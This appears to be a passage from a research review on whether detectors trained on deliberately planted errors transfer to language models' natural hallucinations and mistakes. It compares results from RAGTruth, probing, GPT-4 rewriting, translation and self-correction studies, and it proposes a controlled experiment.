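| Trained on planted errors | 90% | 60% |
| Trained on natural errors, case 1 | 70% | 62% |
| Trained on natural errors, case 2 | 70% | 85% |

In case 1, a detector trained on planted errors scores only two points lower on the natural test than one trained on natural errors, so the natural errors are just harder to detect. In case 2, it scores 25 points lower.

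The two training sets should be the same size, and the comparison shouldn't depend on how often each detector flags words. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth are faulty, compared with 53% in the English part of PsiloQA. A detector trained on RAGTruth learns from data where errors are rare, so it may flag too few words in PsiloQA, even if it ranks them well by how likely they are to be faulty.

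The AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate.

### Three collections for training and testing

RAGTruth, the collection of source-based answers that includes the ultrasound example, is large enough to train on. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that it has 15,090 training and 2,700 test examples, with answers from three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two annotators labelled each answer. According to Rykov and colleagues, the annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error in 91.8% of cases, and on 78.8% of the marked passages.

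FaithBench consists of model-written summaries that existing detectors disagreed about. At least one detector was wrong about each summary, so the collection is a demanding test but a poor measure of how often detectors fail in ordinary use. It also leaves out any error that all the detectors missed. According to Belikova and Rykov, its labels separate unwanted hallucinations from benign and questionable ones, so scoring need not penalize a detector for accepting a harmless addition.

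HaluEval contains planted errors that ChatGPT wrote on request. Researchers use it to train detectors and as a baseline for newer methods of planting errors.

Natural training data can mislead a detector too. RAGTruth's error rate differs so much between tasks that a detector could raise its score just by recognising the task. It could also learn to recognise the weaker models' writing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends comparing each detector with simple classifiers that use such features, and testing it on a dataset not used to train or tune it.

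### Probes trained on both kinds

The study closest to the full design is CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues' *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). They trained probes, small classifiers that read Llama 2 13B's internal activations as it processes a text, to predict which words the source doesn't support. The tasks were summarising news, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes.

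To collect natural errors, which the researchers call organic, they had the model do these tasks and three annotators mark each output. The errors are partly elicited, because the researchers chose the number of examples in the prompts so that neither faulty nor sound outputs would be rare. To plant errors in the second and third tasks, they changed the source and left the response alone. For example, one response agreed that Elvis was among the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The original source called him one of the century's most significant cultural icons, and the altered source called him one of its "least well-known musicians".

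Probes did well when tested on the kind of data they were trained on, with an F1 above 90% on two of the three tasks. But CH-Wang and colleagues report that the probes generalised poorly from planted errors to natural ones. The probes also generalised poorly from one task to another, so the weakness is at least partly due to how closely probes fit their training data.

The two kinds of data also differed in authorship, since Llama 2 wrote the natural responses and the planted set used reference responses from existing datasets. A probe trained on the planted set was therefore fitted to activations from text the model had only read, then applied to activations from text the model had written. This difference could hurt transfer even if the errors were identical.

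### Planted errors that resemble the target model's

Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, make the best-supported case for training on planted errors, because they tested on natural ones. They had GPT-4 play a chatbot that answers from supplied facts. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer twice, once to remove any hallucinations and once to add one, without being told what kinds of error to add. A small model, T5-base, learned to tell the two sets of rewritten answers apart.

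The test set was 312 unaltered answers from the same GPT-4 chatbot, labelled by crowd workers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same small model on HaluEval and on FADE, an older dataset made by changing the people, places and things named in human-written replies. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound answers.

| Source of errors | Adds an attribute | Adds a new entity | F1 of a detector trained on them |
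|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own answers | 54.0% | 5.0% | not trained |
| Zhang and colleagues' rewritten answers | 53.0% | 16.0% | 76.2 |
| HaluEval | 43.5% | 37.0% | 70.2 |
| FADE | 15.6% | 67.5% | 62.5 |

The detector did better when the mix of planted errors was closer to the mix of natural ones. The best detector that needed no training on planted errors scored 68.7, and one that prompts GPT-4 scored 60.8, so planted errors can produce a useful detector for natural ones. The trained detector is also faster, taking 0.2 seconds per answer compared with 2.8 for the GPT-4 detector.

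The mix of errors may not explain the ranking, though. Zhang and colleagues' training examples were also the only ones based on GPT-4's answers, so they resembled the test answers in style and content. In HaluEval, people wrote the sound training examples and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the detector could partly learn to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. The error types also match only partly, since 31% of GPT-4's natural errors fit none of the named types, compared with 5% of the planted ones.

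Many of the labels were also wrong. When people checked 100 of the answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to be faithful, they found only 51 faithful. About half of the training examples labeled error-free therefore contained an error, yet the detector still beat the alternatives. Better labels might have raised its score. Zhang and colleagues didn't train on natural errors, so their results don't show how much training on planted errors lowered the detector's performance.

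### All twenty errors found, with many false alarms

*HalluPeer* (2026), which studies false statements in reviews of scientific papers, reports a more striking success. The researchers trained a detector based on the open model Qwen3-32B only on reviews with planted errors, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference. It caught all 20 real errors that annotators had found in those reviews.

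It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250. Only about one flag in 14 marked a real error, so someone screening reviews with it would spend most of their time on false alarms. With only 20 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall as low as 83%. Still, the result shows that a detector trained on planted errors can find natural ones, much as training on inserted bugs helped CriticGPT find natural bugs.

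*HalluGen* (2025) reported a weaker result for image restoration, where a program that repairs a degraded image may invent details. A detector trained on planted errors had an AUC of 0.91 on planted details that contradict the degraded image, 0.77 on planted details that are consistent with it, and 0.73 on real outputs. The AUC on real outputs is far below the first figure but close to the second. If most real errors are consistent with the degraded image, much of the drop from 0.91 would reflect how hard such errors are to detect rather than poor transfer.

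### Detectors that met only planted errors

Two other papers from 2024 also argue for planted training data, but neither tested on natural errors.

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, wanted to stop detectors from relying on style. They had a language model list the stylistic features of correct replies, such as tone and length, and told the model generating the false replies to imitate those features. Each false reply also had to follow one of three patterns: nonsense, irrelevant content, or confusion between entities. The trained detectors averaged an F1 of 93.8%, compared with 61.3% for language models given only a few examples.

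Both figures come from tests on the same kind of planted errors. When another language model had written the test errors, the average fell to 84.6%. A detector trained on errors from several models reached 87.8%, and one trained on data made by HaluEval's method reached 76.0%. Training on errors from several models therefore helps with unfamiliar planted errors. It might also help with natural ones, but the experiment can't show this. Xie and colleagues caution that their scores may not match performance in production.

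Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had GPT-4o add hallucinations to real summaries and descriptions from a travel company, because the originals contained too few to study. One summary gave the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars, and GPT-4o added that this was about the price of a new iPhone 14. Training a small detector on such examples improved its scores on similar ones. A model summarising a customer's call is unlikely to make this mistake, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detector would also do better on the summaries the company produces.

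Planted data is also cheaper than human-labeled data. Zhang and colleagues paid about $0.008 for each rewritten answer, compared with $0.20 for each human label. A company can easily regenerate planted data when it changes its model, while the natural errors in RAGTruth come from models that are now several generations old.

Elicited errors with automatic labels are nearly as cheap as planted ones. Rykov and colleagues paid $535 for GPT-4o's labels on PsiloQA, which has about 70,000 examples, and estimate that the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with about 5,900, cost $3,000. That estimate is probably low, because at the annotators' rate of $25 an hour it gives each annotator 36 seconds to read three passages and an answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o's markings overlapped with the annotators' combined markings by 71.0%, compared with 76.8% between pairs of annotators. Rykov and colleagues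 report that detectors trained on PsiloQA transfer well to other benchmarks. Since nobody inserted the errors in PsiloQA, this is evidence for using cheap labels rather than for planting errors.

### The case against, from machine translation

In machine translation, a hallucination is a fluent translation that is detached from the source text. According to *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), Guerreiro, Voita and Martins objected in 2023 that planted errors differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems make. Guerreiro and colleagues described some natural hallucinations that repeat themselves and others that are strongly or fully detached from the source. They found that the system's confidence in its translation often identified hallucinations about as well as much more complex measures.

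Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had no labelled natural errors for Sinhala-to-English translation, so they trained on planted ones. They altered correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, substituting antonyms, exchanging subject and object, or having a model regenerate the sentence with a lot of randomness. Their detector marked wrong words with an F1 of 84.1% on planted errors. None of the five methods was designed to produce repetitive hallucinations. The regenerated sentences also started from English, so they wouldn't include mistakes that come from misreading Sinhala.

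To check whether the editing left traces, the researchers trained another detector without the Sinhala source. It should have been unable to tell whether a translation was faithful, but its sentence-level AUC was 0.85. Some altered sentences evidently read oddly enough to be detected without the source. The main detector also used the source. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own Sinhala sentences, and all of them when they were paired with the wrong ones.

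The researchers also tried combining the detector with the translation system's confidence. When they tuned the weights on planted errors, confidence got a weight of zero, but Guerreiro and colleagues had found it useful on natural errors. This difference would make sense if systems tend to have low confidence when they hallucinate, since an error that someone edits in afterwards is unrelated to the system's confidence. Anyone designing a detector on planted data alone could discard a signal that would help in practice.

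Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on translations of 1,485 sentences by eight real systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but nobody checked which flags were right. The lowest count, 51, is 3.4% of that system's translations. The detector had mistakenly flagged a larger share of correct translations, so all 51 could be false alarms. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke say they have not verified transfer to natural errors.

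### An error injector that matched the model's own mistakes

If planted errors fail because they look different from natural ones, closer imitations should solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this with unusually close imitations in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to get three small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku.

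The researchers first trained the models on correct worked solutions and looked at the mistakes that remained. In multiplication, for instance, models often carried a digit wrongly when adding. They then wrote a program to make the same kinds of mistake. The program made a carrying error in half of the addition steps it altered, and changed digits or added a small random number in the rest.

Next, they trained a second version of each model. Four fifths of its training solutions were correct, and the rest contained one to four planted errors at random places. At each of these places, the program inserted a wrong step and the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" before the correct step. The training taught the model to produce those words and the correct step, but not the wrong step, which it only read.

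To check how well the program imitated the models' mistakes, Wu and colleagues took 100 faulty multiplications by each model and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the step where the model first erred. These included the model's exact mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the program produced the exact mistake more than 15% of the time.

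For the final test, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model next announced a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors came from the program and others from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

| Errors recognised | Planted | Model's own |
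|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Correction carried over poorly to natural errors, even where recognition carried over best. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of its own, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step. The training raised the share of correct final answers by less than five percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, the gain was about ten points for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma did not improve.

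Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own mistakes depend on context in a way that the planted ones don't. Possibly this is because the program puts its errors in random places, so most of them fall on steps the model could do correctly. The model can then learn to flag an error whenever a written result differs from the one it would have given. At a natural error, the written result is what the model would have given, so there is no difference to detect. This would explain why Qwen sometimes repeated the error after announcing it.

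It doesn't fully explain the Sudoku results. A model can catch an illegal Sudoku move by comparing it with the row, column and block, which is easier than finding the right move. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku for this reason, yet Qwen's recognition fell furthest on Sudoku. Qwen may never have learned to check moves against the rules.

The experiment is only partly relevant to error detection. Each model judged the kind of mistakes it makes itself, which can be especially hard, as the results for self-checking on DeltaBench suggest. A detector built on another model wouldn't necessarily share the faulty calculation. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers didn't count false alarms. The experiment still undermines the assumption that planted errors will work as training data once they look like natural ones.

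### Separating the explanations

Three explanations for poor transfer recur in these studies. The planted errors may differ in type from natural ones, the editing may leave traces that a detector learns to use, or the surrounding text may differ from the text the detector is later used on.

The evidence for the first is uneven. When Xie and colleagues left confusion between entities out of the training data for one of their datasets, F1 on that type fell from 85.8% to 45.1%, but leaving out either of the other two patterns made almost no difference. Evidently only some kinds of error have to be in the training data. Yet recognition still fell in Wu and colleagues' work, even though their program covered nearly all of the models' multiplication mistakes.

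The Sinhala data clearly contain traces, but whether they affect transfer is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' detector fell from 76.2 to 68.3 when its sound examples were GPT-4's original answers instead of rewritten ones. The drop is consistent with the detector having learned to spot rewriting, but the labels also got worse, since 41% of the original answers were sound, against 51% of the rewritten ones. When Xie and colleagues tried to match the style of sound replies, scores changed by only about a point.

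The surrounding text differed in CH-Wang and colleagues' study and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but always along with something else.

Researchers could separate these causes by training the same detector on five datasets of equal size and with the same share of faulty examples, then testing each version on the same unseen natural errors.

| Training set | Errors | Surrounding text | Sound examples |
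|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Model's own | Model's own | Unedited |
| Matched | Planted, in the natural mix of types | Model's own | Unedited |
| Different types | Planted, in whatever mix is easiest to make | Model's own | Unedited |
| Different text | Planted, in the natural mix of types | Written by people | Unedited |
| Edited throughout | Planted, in the natural mix of types | Model's own | Given harmless edits |

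If a detector trained on the "matched" set does better than one trained on "different types", the mix of errors matters, and if it does better than one trained on "different text", the surrounding text matters too. If training on "edited throughout" works better than training on "matched", the "matched" detector was relying on traces of editing, because "edited throughout" includes harmless edits to the sound examples, which make those traces useless for finding errors. Any remaining advantage of "natural" over "edited throughout" needs another explanation.

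Wu and colleagues' results suggest looking at where errors fall. Researchers could have the model attempt each task many times, note the steps where it sometimes goes wrong, and plant errors only there. Running the experiment with two detectors, one built on the model that wrote the outputs and one built on a different model, would show how much of the problem is specific to self-checking. RAGTruth's training examples could supply both the natural errors and the error-free answers in which to plant errors, so the experiment wouldn't need new expert labelling.
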